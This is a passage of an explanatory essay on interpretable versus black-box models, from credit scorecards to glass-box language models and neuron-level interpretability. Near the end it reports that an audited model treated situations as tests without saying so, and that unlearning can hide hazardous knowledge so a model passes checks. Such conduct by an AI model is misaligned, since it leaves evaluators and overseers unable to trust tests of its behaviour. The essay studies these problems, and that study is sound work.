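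These networks are also harder to inspect than older black boxes, because they never turn the bank's data into a fixed formula. Each prediction depends on the network's weights and on all the past borrowers in its input. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found that several such networks end by simply comparing how similar cases are. This last step resembles a kernel method and has the same difficulty, because the comparison uses features nobody has named.

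### Two replies to the benchmarks

Rudin objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because in practice analysts read a model, find mistakes in the data, correct them and fit the model again. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data, while the corrections that came from reading the models improved the predictions significantly. The heart rates in the pneumonia data are a similar discovery. This is a strong reason to fit a readable model first but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a black box could use the corrected data too.

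A simple model might also predict better when conditions change. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens in a simple case. A flexible model trained at one hospital learns a linear part, which holds everywhere, and a nonlinear part, which may be weaker at another hospital. A linear model learns only the linear part. If the nonlinear part has an average squared size of 1 at the first hospital, and the second has the same pattern at 30 percent of its strength, the flexible model overshoots by 0.7 and the linear model misses 0.3, so their extra squared errors are 0.49 and 0.09. At 80 percent strength, the extra errors are 0.04 and 0.64. The linear model predicts better whenever the pattern keeps less than half its strength.

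The condition is hard to check before the model is used at the second hospital. Lin and colleagues also warn that a linear model can still fail when the relationship that changes is itself linear. The asthma weight represented such a relationship, and it would have failed as soon as hospitals began sending asthmatics home.

Cheng and colleagues also used a second benchmark, BeyondArena, which gives some evidence about real changes in the data. Some of its 142 datasets test a model on later periods or new groups. Pretrained networks still held the top places for predicting quantities, so flexible models do not generally seem to lose their lead under such conditions. However, the overall ranking mixes these datasets with ordinary ones.

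### Why an accurate simple model might exist

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. It is based on the Rashomon set, the collection of models that predict almost equally well on the same data. This set is often large because limited data cannot narrow the choice to one model. If the models in the set also make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function, and that function will be nearly as accurate.

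The best example uses arrest records from Broward County, Florida. CORELS, a program that searches for the rule list with the best balance of accuracy and length, found one with three rules. The list predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors.

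The argument requires the Rashomon set to be large and varied, and the simple family to contain a model close to one in the set. A million additive models with slightly different weights would make a large set but would not show that three rules are enough. Membership in the set also depends on the tolerance for error. An EBM belongs to the set for bike rentals only if the analyst counts an error 46 percent above the best as "almost equal".

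Rudin says only that such sets "probably" contain interpretable models, and she takes similar performance by very different algorithms as a sign that the set is large. The benchmarks fit this. On the FICO data, where no method predicts repayment very well, nearly all of the better methods tie, including a simple model. On bike rentals, performance varies widely between methods, so the argument gives little reason to expect a simple model to perform best.

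Finding the best short rule list or points table is computationally hard in the worst case, although CORELS finished in under a minute on the Florida data. An expert also has to say what would count as interpretable. Rudin accepts that this takes more work than training a black box, but considers the extra work small compared with the harm from a flawed high-stakes decision.

A large set also means that a reader can learn less from any one model, as the contradictory GAMs of Chang and colleagues showed. This is consistent with the premise that an interpretable model explains itself, because Rudin means an explanation of the model, not of the world. Rudin welcomes the variety because experts can choose the version they find most sensible. But a judge who reads the chosen version should know that its rules depend on the experts' preferences as well as the data.

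### In defence of post-hoc explanations

Some defenders of black boxes dispute the premise that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful. Rudin's logic applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but a statement about one decision can be incomplete and still exactly true. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such statements, called counterfactual explanations, in 2018. For example, a bank might tell an applicant, "With $5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan," and it can check this by rerunning the model with the lower figure.

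Rudin objects that such statements, even if true, are not enough. Many changes might reverse a decision, and the bank does not know whether an applicant would find it easier to pay off debt or to get a better job. This is a fair complaint about usefulness, but it applies to simple models too. A scorecard makes it easy to list every change that would work, but the applicant still has to choose among them.

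Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, concedes that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful but denies that this makes them useless. Human experts make reliable decisions, even though studies of their attention show that the reasons they give often differ from what they looked at. Scientists also learn from models they know to be simplified. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can justify a belief if researchers state its limits and test what it suggests. For instance, an explanation of a medical model may point to a biological mechanism, which researchers can then look for in an experiment.

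This defence works best in science, which is the only use Oh claims for it. Scientists justify their conclusions by experiment, so a misleading explanation wastes some time and is then discarded. When a prisoner is refused parole, there is no such experiment to check the explanation. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random guessing, and cites research showing that many popular ones don't. The defence therefore doesn't answer most of Rudin's case about decisions on individuals.

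Rudin's own paper contains some support for imperfect explanations. It describes a neural network that relied partly on the word "portable" when reading chest X-rays, because the word appeared on images from one kind of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem. Relevance maps did expose a similar problem when they revealed the copyright tag on the horse photographs. An explanation that is wrong about a tenth of decisions can still help find a large fault, but it isn't good enough to establish why one person was refused.

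The user studies give a different reason to doubt the premise that an interpretable model provides its own explanation. People shown a complete and accurate model often misread it or overlooked its errors. Rudin's definition can accommodate this finding, because a model that its users cannot use would not count as interpretable. But then a hospital or bank cannot rely on the model's form, and has to test the model on those users before claiming that it provides its own explanation.

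Rudin proposed two rules for governments. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is weaker than it looks, because a company could often point to a small advantage for its black box on current benchmarks. The milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It could be applied without settling whether black boxes are more accurate in general, and the reports would show a regulator whether the accuracy gap in a particular case is closer to the gap for credit or the one for bike rentals.

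## Whether frontier AI systems could be replaced by glass-box models

A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model if it fits an EBM and a black box to the same table. Nobody can make that comparison for a frontier system such as a large language model, because no scorecard or EBM can summarise a contract or write a program. Some people still want readable models to replace such systems, or want nobody to build systems that people do not understand. These demands are quite different, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

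### Three demands

The most modest demand is to use interpretable models for particular decisions. Rudin's "Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable ..." makes this demand for high-stakes decisions. A bank could meet it and still let its staff draft letters with a language model, as long as it uses a scorecard to decide who gets a loan.

Some people make the more ambitious demand that general-purpose models be readable by design. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes Bryon Aragam as saying that even an enormous network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". Adebayo (2024) writes in *Interpretable Intelligence* that the start-up Guide Labs aims to build models "engineered, from the ground up, to be auditable, steerable, and understandable".

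The strictest demand is that no one build powerful AI systems until people understand them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of advanced AI systems in a 2025 essay that it is "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", but Anthropic keeps building such systems while it studies them. People can support a halt without believing that a glass-box alternative exists.

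### A weighted sum over words

Language models already end with a linear model. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the last step takes 4,096 internal numbers and computes a weighted sum of them for each of the 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model might produce next, using 525 million weights in total. Each sum has the same simple form as a credit score, but the 4,096 numbers have no names, so this step is no easier to read than the linear classifier that recognised horses from Fisher vectors.

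The alternative is to use features that people do understand, such as words, but a sum over words misses too much of a text's meaning. Suppose an additive model rates a landlord's reference by adding up one number per word. "Reliable" should score higher than "careless", and "not reliable" should score lower than "not careless". But "not" adds the same number to both phrases, so the second requirement holds only if "reliable" scores lower than "careless", which contradicts the first.

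Terms for pairs of words would fix this, but there are too many pairs to add them easily. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a linear model that predicts the next word from the previous one needs 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion weights, and one that uses the previous ten words needs 25 billion. Terms for every possible pair of neighbouring words, at just one position, would add 125 trillion. Each weight would still have a plain meaning, such as how much "interest" raises the chance of "rate". But neighbouring words are strongly correlated, so the weights would be as unstable as those on the two credit bureaus' debt figures.

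Google has run linear models on something like this scale. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan et al., 2013) describes logistic regressions that predicted whether people would click on an advertisement. The models could have billions of features, including the words of the search and of the advertisement. Only a few hundred applied to any one case, so a person could have added up the weights behind a single prediction. Reading the whole model would have been impractical, since a billion weights would take 32 years to read at one per second.

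The company rejected a method that saves memory by making unrelated features share a weight, partly because its engineers preferred features they could interpret. In some of the models, however, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples, so the software had to leave most of these out. To judge whether a change had improved a model, the engineers used a tool that showed its performance separately by country, search topic and page layout. They therefore checked some of the largest linear models in the world largely as one would check a black box, by comparing predictions with outcomes.

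### Does the difficulty come from matrices or from the world?

Yudkowsky has often described modern AI systems as "giant inscrutable matrices". The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied in 2023 with the essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, which argues that the search for something easier to read is probably hopeless. The argument has three steps:

1. All the general intelligence we know of, in animals and in machines, comes from huge numbers of simple, connected units. Decades of work on hand-designed systems produced nothing comparable.
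2. Of all such systems, matrices on a computer are the easiest to study. Researchers can copy them and read off every number, whereas measuring a single connection in a brain takes great effort.
3. What remains hard comes from the subject matter. Any model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 does has to represent much of what people write about, and would be hard to read whatever its form.

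The first step is an inference from a long record of failure and, by the essay's own account, not a proof. The third step matters most here because it implies that a model as capable as a frontier system would not be a glass box, even if it were designed as one.

One reply to the essay was that interpretability research assumes a network contains an algorithm people could write down, in which case programmers might have written it directly. 1a3orn answered that a readable version may exist even if no one could have found it before the network was trained. For example, people can convert a common type of neural network into an equivalent decision tree, but for many tasks no tree-growing method would have found that tree in a reasonable time.

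Chess provides some evidence for both sides. For decades, programmers wrote the formulas that chess engines used to judge positions. These formulas added up points for pieces, king safety and other features, and they helped engines beat the world's best players. In 2020, Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, added a small neural network that judged positions better, and in 2024 it dropped the hand-written formula. So an engine with a glass-box component can play at a superhuman level, but a neural network may still do that component's job better. Even the old Stockfish's moves were hard to predict from its readable formula, because each choice depended on scores for millions of positions.

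In another reply, a researcher who studies the inside of networks accepted that readable alternatives are unlikely but argued that networks are confusing partly for reasons unrelated to the complexity of the world. Researchers can test the essay's third step by changing a network's structure while keeping its training text and accuracy the same, as the experiments with sparse networks described below do.

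A more readable learning algorithm would not solve the problem either. Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which Wyeth describes as intuitive speculation, points out that the procedure for training a language model is already fairly short, while the trained model is enormously complicated. It cites a theorem by Shane Legg that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. A short program for intelligence would therefore have to become complicated as it learned. It would have what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, but might have no other kind of transparency.

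This argument allows for a system in which people could read the part that determines its goals, even if its billion facts about tyres and penguins stayed obscure. Nobody has built a frontier system like this, and Wyeth doubts that a simple algorithm would make it easier to tell what goals the finished system is pursuing.

### Language models made of counts

Some researchers have tried to build readable language models. The oldest kind, the n-gram model, predicts the next word by counting what followed the last few words wherever they appear in a collection of text. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues revived it with infini-gram, which searches five trillion tokens for the longest match with the end of the user's text.

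Infini-gram sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that starts there, so that all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. Finding a phrase in a sorted list of five trillion entries takes about 43 steps, because each step halves the part left to search. Suppose the text so far ends with "refused the loan because of", and this is the longest ending that also appears in the collection. If it occurs there 200 times and is followed by "her" 30 times, the model gives "her" a probability of 15 percent. It does not use anything earlier in the text, even a sentence saying that the applicant is a man.

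Anyone can check such a prediction by looking up the passages behind it. The model needs almost no training, but its index takes about 7 bytes per token, or 35 terabytes in total. The model predicted the next token of human-written text correctly 47 percent of the time, and over 75 percent of the time when it found a match of about sixteen tokens or more. Long matches are more likely in text that somebody has written before, so these figures are little evidence of how well the model would handle new problems. Liu and colleagues also combined infini-gram with neural language models, which improved the networks' predictions. They warned that the combination was still not ready to replace ordinary models for writing text, because occasional irrelevant predictions could cause it to go wrong.

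Eunji Kim and colleagues addressed part of this weakness later in 2024 with Induction-Gram. Besides searching the collection, it searches the user's own text for an earlier phrase similar to the latest one, and suggests the word that followed it. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a letter, the model can suggest "Okafor" after the next "Ms", even if the name is nowhere in the collection. This improved next-word accuracy by up to 26 percentage points over earlier interpretable models. But a small neural network determines which phrases count as similar. A reader can see which earlier phrase the model used but not why the network rated the two phrases as similar, a limitation it shares with kernel methods.

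### A layer of named concepts

In a concept-bottleneck model, most of the network is opaque, but its output must pass through a layer whose units have names. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built language models this way in 2024. Their text classifiers scored a document on many concepts and then computed a weighted sum of the scores. Their text generator had only a few named concepts, such as positive and negative sentiment, and needed unnamed units to carry everything else. The researchers trained the unnamed units not to carry information about the named concepts, so that this information would have to pass through the named units.

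Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) applies the idea on a larger scale, in a model of the same name. The company says the model can trace any token it generates to its input text, to human-understandable concepts, and to its training data. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and, by the company's account, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

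Near its output, such a model is close to the linear models of earlier sections. If concept k has activation cₖ, and wₖ is its fixed weight for a given token, the concepts together add

c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …

to that token's score. The share due to each concept is therefore exact, which LIME's approximations cannot offer. But the activations come from a network with billions of weights. A user might learn that the concept "financial risk" made the model write "refuse", but not what made the network activate that concept. If a bank's credit score used a feature called "untrustworthiness" that came from a neural network, few people would call the score transparent.

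A critic, in a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the possibility that the labelled concepts do not cause the model's decisions. The critic's description suggests that training pushes the concept units to match labels, which could make the model look interpretable without making it so. If suppressing a concept changes the output, that is good evidence that the concept has an effect, but it does not show that the unit encodes only what its label says. A unit labelled "medicine" might also help to encode the writer's age, and a reader would then wrongly conclude that age played no part.

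Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as the computing power used for training increased a thousandfold. This is evidence that models need not become less interpretable as they become more capable. But the interpretable models could still be less capable, by a constant margin, than ordinary models trained with the same resources. A model with eight billion weights is also far smaller than frontier systems are thought to be.

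### Networks with few connections

OpenAI tried to make the computation itself readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, the software set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one in a thousand remained. These zeros remove connections inside the network, rather than input features as the lasso's zeros do.

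The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of a set of simple coding tasks. They replaced as many units as possible with their average values and kept those the model needed to do the task. At similar overall accuracy, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance, so the model depended on it.

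One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. A person can follow the sparse model's method from start to finish:

1. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it was single or double.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention step, which copies information between positions, finds the earlier mark and copies its type.
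3. The model produces the matching mark.

Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text so far. The researchers inferred that a long stretch of other text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and found that it did. They used their understanding of the model to predict how it would fail, which is what Lipton's simulatability is supposed to make possible.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. One way to partly avoid the computing requirement is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two. A researcher could then study a computation in the sparse model and apply what they learn to the ordinary one. But the bridged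 sparse model would be an explanation of the ordinary one, so it would be open to Rudin's objection that an explanation can be wrong about the model it describes.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse models have an explanation that passes two complementary checks, which is not true of ordinary models. Counting only non-zero weights matters because a zero is easy to explain, since it means that two units are not connected. In a sparse model, the share of all weights with an explanation would therefore be high even if nobody could explain any of the non-zero ones.

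These results count against part of 1a3orn's argument. The sparse and ordinary models had comparable accuracy on the same kind of text, but their circuits differed 16-fold in size, so a network's structure does affect how hard it is to read. But the results also support the essay's practical conclusion, because the sparse models need a hundred times as much computing power and a company could not adopt them for a frontier system today.

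### How much of an ordinary network can people read?

The case for building a different kind of model also depends on how opaque ordinary ones are, and in late 2026 several groups reported that they are less opaque than most researchers had thought. These groups studied neurons, the units in a network's intermediate layers. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the network's running state. For years the standard view was that neurons mix unrelated concepts, so researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders.

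*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) goes further. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of neurons' activations) had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of what looked like mixing to neurons growing from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself".

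Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and therefore 3.3 million poles, so even an unexplained share of 2 to 4 percent amounts to between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this more exactly on a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the parts they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model distinguished passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73 percent of the performance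 that could be restored.

This is strong evidence that the descriptions contain real information, but 95 percent accuracy is less impressive for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the predictions are wrong 5 percent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, there would be 95 correct predictions that the neuron fires and about 5,000 false ones.

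Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

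So people can increasingly say what the parts of an ordinary network mean, which is decomposability. Simulatability is another matter. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if their error was to rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total:

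| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days to go through a single token in the largest Gemma model. inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 percent of neurons in Tigges and colleagues' test rises to about 18 percent when the count includes an always-active block of neurons that the test had left alone. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12 percent.

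Sceptics of this line of research think it will always fail because of such numbers. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that frontier models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to fit in about a paragraph. It therefore has to leave out rare and unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead.

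The argument from size is convincing when the goal is to understand a whole model at once, but it is weaker when the question is narrower. A rejected applicant needs to know why one application failed, and the answer may be short even if the model is huge. The quotation-mark circuit was also short, although the model did many other things.

The article also says that the returns from this research have been "roughly nonexistent", which is now out of date because of later work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying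 so. The researchers confirmed this with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and not truthful descriptions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons also help auditors discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of these seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

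The new neuron descriptions may still fail in unusual cases. The sceptical article cites a 2021 study of the language model BERT, in which a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until the researchers tried another dataset and the pattern disappeared. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for the new descriptions to be tested the same way, on text such as gibberish, attempts to trick the model, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn on the spot. A description that works only on ordinary web pages would be of limited use, since people mostly want to understand a model to predict what it will do in untested situations.

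### Which demand survives

The demand to use simple models for particular decisions is the most defensible, because it does not require a glass-box model that can do everything. A bank could meet it while still using a language model to read an applicant's letters and fill in the number of late payments, as long as a scorecard made the decision. An officer could check that number against the letters, which is much easier than checking the language model's reasoning. However, the scorecard would have no place for an applicant's explanation that the payments were late because of a stay in hospital. The demand also does not apply where the text itself is the product, as with a translation or a computer program.

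Nobody has yet built a capable general model that is readable by design. Models made of counts are readable but not capable enough. Steerling-8B is fairly capable, but people can read only its last steps. The sparse transformers are readable throughout, but only on simple tasks, and they are too inefficient for frontier use. The best argument for still pursuing such models is that the field has barely tried, and that readability sometimes requires no sacrifice. Cammarata retrained an early image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret before the changes, and 99 to 100 percent were afterwards. Those improvements were meant only to help deep networks learn better, so people who aimed at readability might achieve more.

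If developers met the demand to build nothing that people do not understand, they would have to give up frontier capability, because no existing method provides that understanding for a whole frontier system. But supporters of the demand can accept every argument against glass-box alternatives and reply that if readable systems this powerful are impossible, that is a reason not to build the unreadable ones. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* concedes that the lack of alternatives "could be very bad news".

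One objection is that people rely on many things they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown because trials have shown that they work, and counting errors by group revealed the bias in Amsterdam's welfare model when its curves could not. The supporters' best answer is that such tests are reliable only if the thing tested behaves the same way outside the test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, which a drug cannot do, and a model can pass an examination meant to show that its hazardous knowledge is gone when that knowledge is only hidden. Understanding how a system works inside therefore matters more for frontier models than it did for a scorecard. How much understanding would be enough is still unclear, because failing to find a dangerous mechanism among millions of neurons does not prove that it is absent.
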